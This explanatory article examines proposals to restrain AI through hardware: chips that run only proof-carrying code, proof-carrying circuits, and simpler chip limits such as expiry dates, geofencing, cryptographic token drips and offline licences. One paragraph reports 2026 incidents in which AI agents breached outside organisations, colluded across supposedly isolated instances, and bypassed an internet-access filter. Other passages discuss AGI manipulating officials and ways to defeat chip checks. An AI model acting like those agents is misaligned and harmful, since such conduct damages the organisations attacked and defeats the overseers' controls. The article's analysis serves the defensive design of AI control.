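# Hardware that runs only code proven safe, as a substitute for restraining AI by law

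## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

Provably compliant hardware would act only after checking a mathematical proof that the action obeys a safety rule. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed it for the chips that run artificial intelligence, and also for DNA synthesisers, drones, robots and weapons. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher who has written about the dangers of autonomous software since the 2000s. If every powerful AI chip required a proof of safety, none would run a system that lacked one, and restraining dangerous AI would depend much less on courts, inspectors and treaties.

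### Safe AI, one domain at a time

The proposal addresses a problem that remains even if researchers learn to build safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes one plan for building it, called guaranteed safe AI. The plan needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which sets out what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which certifies that the AI meets the specification, to the extent that the world model is right. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's seventeen authors.

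Building a world model of an electricity grid is a large but familiar kind of engineering job. Nobody has a world model of everything a general-purpose AI might affect, so practical work proceeds one domain at a time. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, built a programme around the idea, directed by David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits for a given application, such as balancing a grid or optimising clinical trials.

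Even if a verified controller keeps a national grid within its limits, it does nothing about a general-purpose AI that somebody else runs on other chips without any proof. A DNA synthesiser that screens orders has the same limitation, because a customer whose dangerous order is refused can take it to a laboratory whose machine does no checking. Dalrymple and his co-authors acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless people implement them globally, but they leave that half of the problem to others. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) offers a partial answer, the hope that safe AI will make civilisation resilient enough to reduce the risk from "rogue AIs" to an acceptable level. That is an ambitious hope for a programme for which ARIA set the goal of a demonstration "in at least one narrow domain". The programme also changed course in November 2025. According to ARIA's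 *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier AI had advanced so fast that the agency would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden its mathematical toolkit instead.

Safe AI systems may not outcompete harmful ones. In a set of posts that includes *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), Omohundro argued that harmful systems have an advantage because no safety limits hold them back. They can be more aggressive and use their resources more efficiently, so safe systems need more resources just to keep level. If he is right, something has to restrain unverified AI itself, meaning any AI system that runs without a proof that it meets a safety specification. This includes every current frontier model.

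Events between July and September 2026 made the question practical. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* by Axios (August 2026). On 20 September an agent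 in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company had then paused work on its most capable models much more widely. Both pauses were voluntary and did not bind any other company.

### Specification, proof and checker

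The proposed alternative rests on three ideas from logic and computer science: the formal specification, the proof and the proof checker. A formal specification is a rule written in a mathematical language, precise enough that one can prove whether a program meets it. For example, the maker of a lift wants it never to move with its doors open, so the specification might state that the motor is never on while the doors are open. A proof is a chain of small steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. It might start from the lift at rest with its doors shut, then show that no instruction in the control program leads from a permitted condition to the forbidden one. A proof checker is a small program or circuit that tests every step of the finished proof and accepts or rejects it.

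Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking it is easy. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack, where the needle is easy to recognise once somebody has found it. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so people could let an AI they distrust write it.

The proof covers only the lift's program and assumes that the door sensor works. If the sensor sticks, the lift can move with its doors open even though the proof is correct. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, makes the general point that theorems are only as good as the models behind them.

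### The path in the 2023 paper

Tegmark and Omohundro propose three steps. First, AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge. Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a great many numerical weights, already do this well. Second, AI rewrites these discoveries as proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. Third, the world adopts an industry standard for hardware and operating systems that run only such code, with specifications that grow stricter as the risk grows.

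They call the rewriting the controversial part. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, a network would learn how to do a task, and ordinary verified software would then carry it out. Tegmark's talk included a small demonstration. He and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automatic tool to turn what it had learned into a Python program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. He fairly called it a toy example, since it shows that these steps can work for a task whose correct algorithm is simple and already well known.

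Even if that scaled up, the first two steps would leave the gap open, because they would only supply safe software to people who want it. The hardware standard would apply to people who would rather skip the proof. The paper defines five terms, mainly to specify what such a standard would consist of.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Any system (hardware, software, social or a mixture) that provably meets a formal specification | The general category |
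| Proof-carrying code | Software that comes with a proof that running it will meet a formal specification | A login program with a proof that nobody gets in without valid credentials |
| Provably compliant hardware | Physical hardware whose operation a provable contract governs | A GPU that will not run code without a proof |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification | A gate on a drone or a DNA synthesiser |
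| Provable meta-contract | A provable contract that governs how other provable contracts are made and changed | Voting rules for amending a contract |

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI computation. The list follows the order of the paper's main text. The paper's summary table puts hardware before code and defines hardware more loosely, as anything physical that provably meets a specification, so a good lock would count. Each item in the list controls the one above it. A meta-contract determines what contracts may exist, a contract determines what a piece of hardware may do, and the hardware determines what code can run. The definitions also depend on one another. Compliant hardware is hardware under a provable contract, and a provable contract is in turn "secure hardware" that performs a check. The whole structure therefore depends on what "secure"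 means, which the definitions don't explain.

To show how the parts work together, Tegmark and Omohundro borrow a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. A terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise it, spreads it by drone and publicises the attack with automated accounts. In their version, the group faces a check at every stage. The design software will not produce a molecule without a proof that it is safe for people. Data-centre GPUs will not run an AI program without a safety certificate, and the factories that make GPUs will not sell one without this check built in. The synthesiser and the drone each require their own proof, and the media platforms require evidence that an account belongs to a human.

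These gates check different kinds of evidence. Evidence that somebody is human is a credential rather than a mathematical proof, so the authors allow a provable contract to check cryptographic signatures as well as proofs. The rule "safe for people" is far harder to write than "no login without a password", and they advise starting with the easy rules. They would install the gates first in nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then in GPUs, GPU factories and the supply chains behind them. They remark that control of the chip sector could also limit how fast frontier AI advances, which would make the scheme a means of restraint as well as safety.

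A law works through the expectation of punishment. Their boldest claim is that compliance with a provable contract would be secured "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but by the provable physical impossibility of violating it. In their account, hardware of this kind could no more run forbidden code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. Tegmark drew the same contrast in his talk, using "provable" to mean that the laws of physics would rule the harm out, rather than in the weaker sense of persuading a judge.

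This goes further than Omohundro went ten years earlier. In his 2013 post on mathematical proof, he held that one can constrain a purely digital computation precisely but a physical system only probabilistically, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory. He thought the best one could hope for was a tight bound on the probability of a bad outcome. Because a chip is a physical object, his earlier, more modest claim seems the better guide. The 2023 paper in effect concedes this, since its list of open problems includes a working framework for provably compliant hardware and a formal model of tamper detection. The scheme would require a chip that physically cannot run code that hasn't been proven safe, and nobody had built one.

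### The case against relying on regulation

Tegmark had already tried a more ordinary kind of restraint in March 2023, when he helped initiate an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in AI development, according to The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof*. By September, he and Omohundro were arguing that the usual ways of restraining AI would fail. Governments were drafting rules, but the two saw little sign that these would withstand the competition among companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.

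Their second reason, which seems their strongest, is that models can be copied. Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, and within a week somebody had leaked its weights, which spread over the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Even if the leading laboratories are extremely careful, people with bad intentions can run open models on whatever hardware they can get, and "normal political or corporate processes" cannot stop them. Fining a company does not recall a file that strangers have copied, so the computer that runs the file is the obvious remaining point of control. In a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro extends the argument to liability law. A victim can sue only if someone can trace the harm to its source, and he expects AGI to be able to hide its origins and erase audit records. Courts also award damages only after the harm has occurred. He notes that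 Meta reports more than a billion downloads of its open Llama models, which people can adapt on consumer video cards. This is a problem for his own proposal too, because those cards run code without checking that it has been proven safe.

The third reason is that an AGI might persuade, bribe or blackmail officials. The rules for launching a nuclear weapon, for example, are carried out by military personnel working from classified manuals. Giving a few people control over a catastrophic decision makes them targets. Omohundro's later essay argues against the common advice to keep "humans in the loop" because people think too slowly to supervise an AGI's individual actions and including them invites manipulation. He would have humans write the rules in advance and leave the enforcement to machines. This may not remove the risk of manipulation, since people must still write and amend the specifications,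 and an AGI that could manipulate military officers could presumably manipulate them too.

The paper acknowledges part of this difficulty. It says that corporations have become steadily better at regulatory capture, or bending regulators to their own interests, and that no amount of technical safety work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. This is a reason to distrust regulators, but it is an equally strong reason to distrust whoever controls the contracts.

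### Where the idea came from

Tegmark and Omohundro trace their approach to Tegmark's 2018 conference talk "Intelligible Intelligence" and to Omohundro's article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (preprint 2013). Some of the ideas appeared earlier, in Omohundro's 2011 slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI*. There he listed properties that a designer should prove about an AI program: that it runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably under specified conditions and limits its own self-improvement. A first generation of limited, provably safe systems would help to design a second, and so on. In 2013 he compared this to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch until the arch can stand by itself.

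In these early versions, the restriction applies to the program. A responsible builder proves that the program will run only on certain machines, but a reckless builder can skip the proof and go ahead anyway. To deal with reckless builders, Omohundro proposed a "global immune system" in his slides and, in his 2013 posts, an infrastructure that would detect dangerous systems early and stop them. He recognized that this could lead to pervasive surveillance, and he hoped that intelligent systems could limit monitoring to precisely specified dangers and provably keep everything else private.

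The 2023 paper moves the restriction into the hardware. This version probably grew out of the earlier one through the smart contract, an agreement written as a program that carries out its own terms, which the computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed in the 1990s and the Ethereum blockchain later put into practice. Omohundro (2014), in *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, called such contracts "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on AI systems. Provable contracts extend them from digital payments to physical devices. Omohundro (2015), in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, described proof as the only path that appeared to be open, a phrase repeated in the 2023 paper's subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI".

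### What the hardware would be a substitute for

It is easy to slide between several claims here, because "instead of law" can mean at least three things.

In the most modest version of the proposal, machines enforce a law but don't replace it. A legislature or regulator decides what AI systems must satisfy, and chips apply the decision automatically, without waiting for an inspector to notice a breach or a court to punish one. This version is the closest to what Tegmark and Omohundro describe when they turn to policy. Their scheme, which they compare to drug approval, starts with a statute that requires hardware makers to build in a check based on standards society has agreed on.

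Omohundro says in the later essay that provable contracts must be integrated with legal systems, so he does not go as far as claiming that the hardware could replace law itself. On that larger claim, no legislature would need to act if chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers adopted the standard voluntarily. The paper's phrase "global industry standard" can suggest this, as can the proposal's roots in smart contracts, which Szabo intended to be enforced by property "instead of" law. Voluntary adoption would also have to be nearly complete to be useful, since one large manufacturer selling chips without the check would give unverified AI a place to run. The competitive pressure that the authors expect to defeat regulation would reward that manufacturer.

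The largest claim is that two rival states that cannot trust each other's promises would need no treaty on dangerous AI, because the hardware would restrict them both. Omohundro comes close to this when he writes that provable contracts can extract trusted results from untrusted AGIs "running on untrusted hardware in untrusted countries", but he means answers that arrive with a proof of their correctness. The recipient can rely on such an answer and still know nothing about what else the other country's computers are doing, which is what a treaty would have to settle. Replacing the treaty would require the rival's own data centres to run on locked chips, which refuse any work that fails their built-in rule. The rival's engineers would also have to be unable to remove the lock, even with physical access to the chips and their government's support.

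## How a chip would check a proof before running a program

Proof-carrying code dates from the 1990s, when George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, were looking for a way to let strangers' programs run inside the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. Programs run fast there, but the kernel can reach all of the computer's memory, so one bad instruction can crash the machine or expose other users' data. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) showed how a kernel could accept a program from anybody if a proof of its safety came with it.

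### From policy to proof

The host, the machine that will run the program, first publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a precondition, which describes the machine's state when the program starts, and a list of the rules of inference that a proof may use. It also includes a mechanical procedure that turns any program into a single logical statement, which is true only if the program obeys the policy. Necula and Lee call this statement the safety predicate.

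The producer, who can be anyone, applies the procedure to the finished program, finds a proof of the statement it produces, and sends the program and proof together. The host applies the same procedure to the program it receives instead of relying on the producer's statement, because a dishonest producer could attach a valid proof of something else. The host then checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier steps by one of the listed rules, and that the proof ends with the statement the host computed. If both checks pass, the host runs the program at full speed, any number of times, without checking anything again.

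The proof requires an exact definition of "safe". Necula and Lee define it by describing an imaginary processor that works like the real one, except that it tests every address before reading or writing there and stops if the policy doesn't permit the access. A program is safe if this never happens when it runs. The proof shows that every test would succeed, so the real processor can skip the tests and behave identically. A digital signature shows only where a program came from, and, as Necula and Lee point out, people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

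### One write to a 100-cell array

The program below takes a whole number x as input and writes to an array of 100 cells, numbered 0 to 99. The policy allows a program to write to cell i only if 0 ≤ i < 100.

| Line | Instruction | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If x < 0, stop | If x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 99, then 0 ≤ x < 100 |
| 2 | If x > 99, stop | If x ≤ 99, then 0 ≤ x < 100 |
| 3 | Set i to x | 0 ≤ x < 100 |
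| 4 | Write 7 into cell i | 0 ≤ i < 100 |
| 5 | Stop | Nothing |

The host fills in the last column from the bottom up. Nothing can go wrong at line 5. Line 4 writes to cell i, so the policy's condition must hold there. Line 3 copies x into i, so before it the same condition must hold for x. The program gets past line 2 only if x is at most 99, so the condition matters only in that case, and line 1 narrows the case further to numbers that aren't negative. The entry for line 1, taken for every whole number x, is the statement that the producer has to prove. A proof might go like this:

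1. Suppose that x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 99.
2. From step 1, 0 ≤ x.
3. From step 1, x ≤ 99.
4. By arithmetic, 99 < 100.
5. From steps 3 and 4, x < 100.
6. From steps 2 and 5, 0 ≤ x < 100.
7. So, whatever x is, if x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 99, then 0 ≤ x < 100.

Step 5 uses the rule that if a ≤ b and b < c, then a < c. The other steps use equally simple rules. Step 7 matches the statement that the host computed, so the host accepts the proof without having run the program or tried any value of x.

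Suppose somebody changes line 2 to "If x > 100, stop" by mistake. The host computes a new statement: for every x, if x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 100, then 0 ≤ x < 100. The old proof ends with a different statement, so the host rejects it. The producer can't repair the proof, because the new statement is false when x is 100 and sound rules never prove a false statement. On a machine without the proof check, the program would write to the memory just past the end of the array when x is 100.

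If line 4 writes 8 instead of 7, the last column stays the same and the old proof still passes, because the policy doesn't restrict what the program writes. If line 2 becomes "If x > 50, stop", the program is still safe, but the statement has changed, so the host rejects the old proof and the producer must send a new one. A rejection therefore shows only that the host has no valid proof of safety. If every powerful chip worked this way, the rule would also exclude safe programs whose makers could not find a proof.

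Necula and Lee's own first example is slightly harder. A kernel keeps a table with a tag and a piece of data for each user, and the user's program may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Their checker, about five pages of C code, took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof for a seven-instruction program.

### The packet-filter experiment

The main experiment used packet filters, short programs that scan packets of data arriving from a network and select the ones an application needs. Necula and Lee wrote four by hand in machine-level code. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area but write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, which guaranteed that every filter would finish. They ran the tests on a workstation with a 175-megahertz processor.

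| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Program with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) | Memory for checking (kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| 3 | IP or address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

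The proofs were about three times as large as the programs. The proof-finding software, which Necula and Lee admit was a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof without help, thousands of times longer than it took to check one. Sometimes it could not find a proof until a programmer supplied a missing fact of arithmetic.

The filters were fast because they needed no checks while running. The standard method of the time, which interpreted each filter step by step, was about ten times slower. Another method inserted a test before each memory access, and the proof-carrying filters ran about 25 per cent faster than that. Compared with this second method, filter 4 had to process 28,000 packets before its speed made up for the time spent checking its proof. That was roughly half a minute of traffic on the measured network.

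These results show that the procedure works and that the check adds almost no overhead. But the programs were tiny and had no loops, and the policy concerned which addresses a program accesses. The results give little indication of how hard it would be to prove something about a large program.

### Why checking is cheap and finding is dear

A proof is a string of symbols, and a checker reads through it once. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics. The checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

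Someone searching blindly for a proof may have to try every string of its length. An alphabet of two symbols gives 2^n strings of length n, so a proof of length 2n may take 2^(2n) tries. If the searcher can split the proof into two halves of length n and find each separately, the number falls to 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, that is a drop from about 1.1 trillion strings to about 2.1 million.

This saving requires knowing the intermediate statement, which the first half of the proof derives from the assumptions and the second half uses to prove the conclusion. If one has to guess the statement too, and it is m symbols long, there are 2^m candidates, each of which may require two searches of 2^n. The total is 2^(m+n+1), which is smaller than 2^(2n) only if m is less than n − 1. Guessing therefore shortens the search greatly only when the statement is much shorter than half the proof. Some proofs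 have no short intermediate statement, because the second half uses many separate facts established in the first.

Programs often divide naturally into parts. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that good programmers split a large program into small parts and have a reason in mind why each part works, and they hope that language models will propose such divisions for proofs. Loops need to be divided too. To prove anything about a loop, the producer supplies an invariant, a condition that is true every time the program returns to the start of the loop. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* gives the example of a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant is that one register always holds a valid list and another always holds a whole number. The invariant cuts the program into pieces without loops, which can be treated as separate programs. Necula and Lee found that this made proofs much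 smaller, and they suggested adding invariants even where there was no loop.

Finding the invariants is difficult. When Necula and Lee moved on from packet filters to a 39-instruction routine with a loop, the host checked the proof in 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the invariant by hand, which they called the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. The problem is undecidable in general, so no method can find a proof in every case where one exists and also recognise every case where none does. When a proof is hard to find, the producer can add a test to the program. If a long calculation always yields a number between 0 and 99 but nobody can prove it, a line that stops the program whenever the number is out of range makes the proof easy, though it slows the program slightly.

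Checking is fast only relative to the length of the proof, and proofs can be very long. Necula and Lee warn that a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the program, especially where the program makes many decisions in a row. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 paths, and a naive proof may deal with each path separately. Their own examples didn't have this problem. They suggest this may be because people find such programs hard to understand and so tend not to write them. An AI that writes programs may not avoid them.

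### Moving the check into the chip

In Necula and Lee's design, the host's owner benefits from the check and could switch it off. The owner of an AI chip might have the most to gain from skipping the check, so Tegmark and Omohundro want the chip itself to enforce it. Their paper doesn't describe how such a chip would start up and load a program, but existing security techniques suggest a plausible design.

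The chip would start by running instructions from read-only memory that nobody can alter after manufacture. These would load the firmware, the chip's built-in control software, after checking that it carries the maker's digital signature. The firmware would include the proof checker and a loader, and only the loader would be able to mark a stretch of memory as runnable. Any way around these checks, such as a debugging connector or an old, signed version of the firmware with a known flaw, would defeat the scheme. Because the chip would accept firmware on the basis of a signature, everything later would depend on whoever holds the signing key, as well as on a proof checker without errors.

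The chip would also need to recognise exactly which program a proof belongs to, which it could do with a cryptographic hash. This is a short number computed from a file, often 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The proof file would contain the hash of its program, and the chip would compare it with the hash of the program it had received. This check is stricter than Necula and Lee's method, because changing 7 to 8 in the array example leaves the old proof valid but changes the hash. The chip must still use their method and compute the safety statement from the program itself, because a dishonest producer could put the right hash on a proof about some other program.

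Hashes are more useful for avoiding repeated work. To address the worry about speed, Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the operating system record which proofs it has checked, so that each program needs checking only once. The chip could keep a list of the hashes of approved programs. The list would have to include the version of the specification each program met, since an approval should lapse when the rules become stricter. It would also need protection as strong as the checker's, because anyone who could add an entry could run a program without a proof.

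The program must also stay the same between the check and when it runs. The simplest solution is to copy it into protected memory, check the copy and run only that. Packet filters couldn't rewrite themselves, since they could write only to 16 bytes of scratch space. But AI software often generates new GPU routines while it is running, to suit the size of the job, and each of them would need a proof before it could start.

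### Whether a model's weights are code or data

For a packet filter, the program was a few hundred bytes of machine code and everything else was data. What counts as "the program" is much less clear on an AI server. A general-purpose processor runs the main software and sends the GPUs a stream of short routines, many of which multiply matrices. It also sends the numbers they work on, including the user's input and the model's weights. The same routine can run in a weather model or a chatbot, and almost everything that distinguishes one chatbot from another is in the weights.

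If the chip treats the weights as data, the proof must hold for all possible weights, just as the array proof holds for every x. Such a proof could show that a routine multiplies correctly and stays within its own memory, but not that the model will never help somebody design a virus, because with some weights it would. The chip would therefore accept the same valid proof for a harmless model and a dangerous one, and run both.

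If the weights count as part of the program, the proof can be about one particular model, and the hash covers every weight. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than a hundred million times as much as the largest packet filter with its proof. Changing a single weight produces a new program, which needs checking again. Training changes the weights at every step, so there is no finished program to prove anything about until training ends. The chip could require a proof about the training software instead, but this would establish little about the resulting model.

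Large models also run on many GPUs at once, each holding only some of the weights, so no single GPU could check a proof about the whole model. Some other component would have to check the proof and then send each GPU a signed permit for its share of the work. Each GPU would check the permit instead of the proof, much as a chip that enforces licences would check a licence.

This problem is older than neural networks. A Python interpreter treats the programs it runs as data, so proving that the interpreter works correctly doesn't protect against a malicious Python program. Software that runs a neural network likewise treats the weights as data, so proving that software correct doesn't show that the network is safe.

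Tegmark and Omohundro avoid part of the difficulty because they expect powerful deployed systems to be ordinary verified code. They don't expect this to make the systems slower. They think neural networks are better at learning, because small adjustments to the weights show how to improve them, but that this advantage disappears once the network has found a good algorithm. Even if they are right, the chip's specification must deal with people who keep using neural networks. If the specification accepts a proof-carrying routine for multiplying matrices and treats the weights as data, anyone can use that routine to run unverified AI. The specification would have to require a proof that covers the weights or exclude neural networks altogether, and the chip would need some way to recognise one.

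In the array example, x could be the output of a neural network that nobody understands, and the proof would still hold, because lines 1 and 2 stop every number outside the range. Proofs of this kind limit how a network's output can affect something we can describe exactly, such as an array. They don't limit what the network computes, or what people do with an answer after reading it.

### Circuits that carry their own proofs

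The nearest precedent in hardware comes from Paderborn University in Germany and concerns field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture by loading a configuration file. Loading a stranger's file therefore installs a circuit that the stranger designed. Drzevitzky, Kastens and Platzner applied Necula and Lee's idea to this problem in *Proof-Carrying Hardware* (2009), and Drzevitzky's later thesis of the same title describes a working prototype.

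The customer specifies what the circuit should do. The producer designs the circuit and must prove that it always gives the same outputs as the specification. The producer feeds the same inputs to both and adds a detector that outputs 1 if their outputs differ. Software translates this combination into a logical formula and searches for a proof that no input can make the detector output 1. The customer extracts the circuit from the producer's file, builds the same combination independently, confirms that the proof is about that combination, and checks each step of the proof. The circuit goes onto the chip only if it passes these checks.

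Drzevitzky measured how long it took to find and check the proofs. The first row of the table comes from a standard collection of logic problems, and the other rows come from arithmetic circuits.

| Problem | Finding the proof (seconds) | Checking it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest benchmark formula (8.9 million clauses) | 255 | 0.8 |
| 64-bit adder and subtractor | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 8-bit multiplier | 15 | 11 |
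| 10-bit multiplier | 256 | 191 |
| 16-bit multiplier | Ran out of memory after 3,732 | None to check |

In the benchmark, checking a proof was more than 300 times faster than finding it, which is the advantage Tegmark and Omohundro count on. That advantage nearly disappears for the multipliers because their proofs are so long. Checking the proof for the 10-bit multiplier also took more memory than finding it, about 650 megabytes against 375. This exception matters because AI chips mostly do multiplication. The multiplier results come from one method of proof on one modest computer, and a better method may give shorter proofs, but nobody can assume that a chip will be able to check every proof quickly.

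The method did better with the circuits Drzevitzky mainly intended it for, which are monitors that decide which parts of a chip may use which areas of memory. Over 32 test cases, finding the proofs took almost 99 per cent of the work, and checking them took the rest. Some of these monitors have an internal state that changes with each tick of the chip's clock. For those, the proof covered only the first 1,000 ticks, which last ten microseconds on a chip running at 100 megahertz.

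Drzevitzky's FPGA was only a model, with a file format designed for the purpose. Commercial makers generally keep their formats secret, and a customer who can't read the file can't extract the circuit from it. An AI chip would raise the same problem if its maker kept the machine instructions secret, because only the maker could then write the procedure that turns a program into a statement to prove.

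*Guaranteeing Properties of Reconfigurable Hardware Circuits with Proof-Carrying Hardware* (Wiersema, 2021) presented the first prototypes on real chips, including certified image filters. The prototypes used a virtual FPGA, which is openly documented and built from the circuits of a commercial FPGA. Wiersema also extended proofs to more properties, such as the longest time a circuit may take to finish. For circuits with an internal state, the methods include invariants that hold at the start and remain true after every clock cycle, so the proof applies however long the circuit runs.

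Together, these projects have built most of the pieces at a small scale. A kernel has checked proofs about short programs, and a customer's computer has checked proofs about circuits before loading the circuits onto a real chip. Drzevitzky explicitly excluded physical attacks on the device. A GPU that must check a proof about a whole AI model before running it, with no way for its owner to bypass the check, is still only a proposal.

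## Limits a chip could enforce without a proof of safety

A chip could restrain unverified AI without checking any proof if it enforced a limit simpler than safety. It might run a program only until a certain date or only in certain countries, or stop working unless somebody keeps sending it permission. Enforcing such a limit doesn't require showing how an AI system behaves, so it would work on today's neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro sketch four such devices near the end of their paper, as applications that others might develop.

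### Dates, places and tokens

The first limit, "mortal AI", is a program with an expiry date, after which compliant hardware would no longer run it. A laboratory could release a model for a year and expect every copy, including stolen ones, to stop working afterwards. The chip would need a clock that its owner can't set back. It would also have to reject programs without a date and check that each date is genuine, for example by verifying a digital signature. Otherwise anyone with a copy could delete the date or write in a later one.

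"Geofenced AI" would run only on hardware whose GPS module places it in a permitted location. Tegmark and Omohundro write that this "could provably guarantee non-proliferation", which seems too strong because a GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite radio signals that a nearby transmitter can imitate. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues warn about such spoofing in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a report based on a workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They suggest using satellite services that authenticate their signals, though chip owners would probably have to install antennas.

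Under "throttled AI", a GPU would need a steady supply of digital tokens, a "crypto drip", to keep operating. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would share them among its chips. The fourth device, a kill switch, would use tokens that expire soon after the regulator issues them. The regulator could shut down every AI system that depends on these tokens by stopping the supply. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to breeding dangerous bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape from the laboratory.

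An uncooperative owner or a rogue AI might block the command from an ordinary off switch. If a chip needs fresh tokens to keep running, blocking them would only stop it sooner. Because the tokens expire quickly, an owner can't save them up. If each lasts a day, the chip stops within a day of the supply ending. But a fault or attack that interrupts the supply would also stop every chip that depends on it, including those doing useful work.

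### Aguirre's three schemes

Tegmark and Omohundro credit the token idea to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark. In *Crypto-fed Computation*, Aguirre (2022) proposed locks inside AI chips that would cut a chip's performance to little or nothing when its supply of cryptographic keys ran out. He noted that chip security was not his field and offered three schemes as starting points.

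In one scheme, the chip has a digital wallet on a blockchain and must destroy some of its coins for each batch of computations. Anyone can watch the wallet, so one organisation could monitor the chip while another supplied the coins. Aguirre was unsure how the chip could confirm that it had destroyed a coin, since the chip's owner might intercept the message and fake the confirmation.

Another scheme pairs the chip with a separate controller. The chip sends a signed request to do a certain number of further computations, and the controller either sends back a signed permission or doesn't. One controller could serve many chips. The messaging software on the chip would have to be free of exploitable flaws, which Aguirre thought might be hard to guarantee.

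The simplest scheme uses a list of secret random numbers. The manufacturer combines each number with a fixed text, hashes the result, and builds the hashes into the chip. To unlock some work, the controller sends one of the numbers. The chip hashes it with the same text, looks for a match among its stored hashes, and erases the match so that each number works only once. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the number, so only someone with the secret numbers can unlock the chip.

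If each number unlocked one day of work, five years of use would need about 1,826 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they would take up only about 58 kilobytes. However, the chip could never do more work than its list allows, and a thief who stole the secret numbers could run it freely.

### Licences, meters and location checks

O'Gara and colleagues describe a more developed version called offline licensing, which has three parts: a licence that permits a certain amount of work, a meter that measures the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The licence is a small signed file, so an operator could carry it into a data centre without an internet connection.

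The licence file's design prevents the obvious forms of cheating. The issuer signs the file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key in memory that the owner can't alter. The file names the chip it is for, so it won't work on another. It also has a serial number, and the chip rejects any file with a lower number than the last one it used, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

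What to meter is less obvious. The options include energy, arithmetic operations, data moved to memory and data sent to other chips. The workshop report cites an argument by James Petrie, one of its authors, for counting clock cycles, because they are fairly easy to count securely and roughly track the number of operations in training. Metering several quantities would make tampering harder, since the owner would have to falsify all of them consistently. A chip can also report signed meter readings without any licence, which informs a regulator but doesn't limit what the chip can do.

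Servers can check a chip's location without satellites. A server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge over the internet, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

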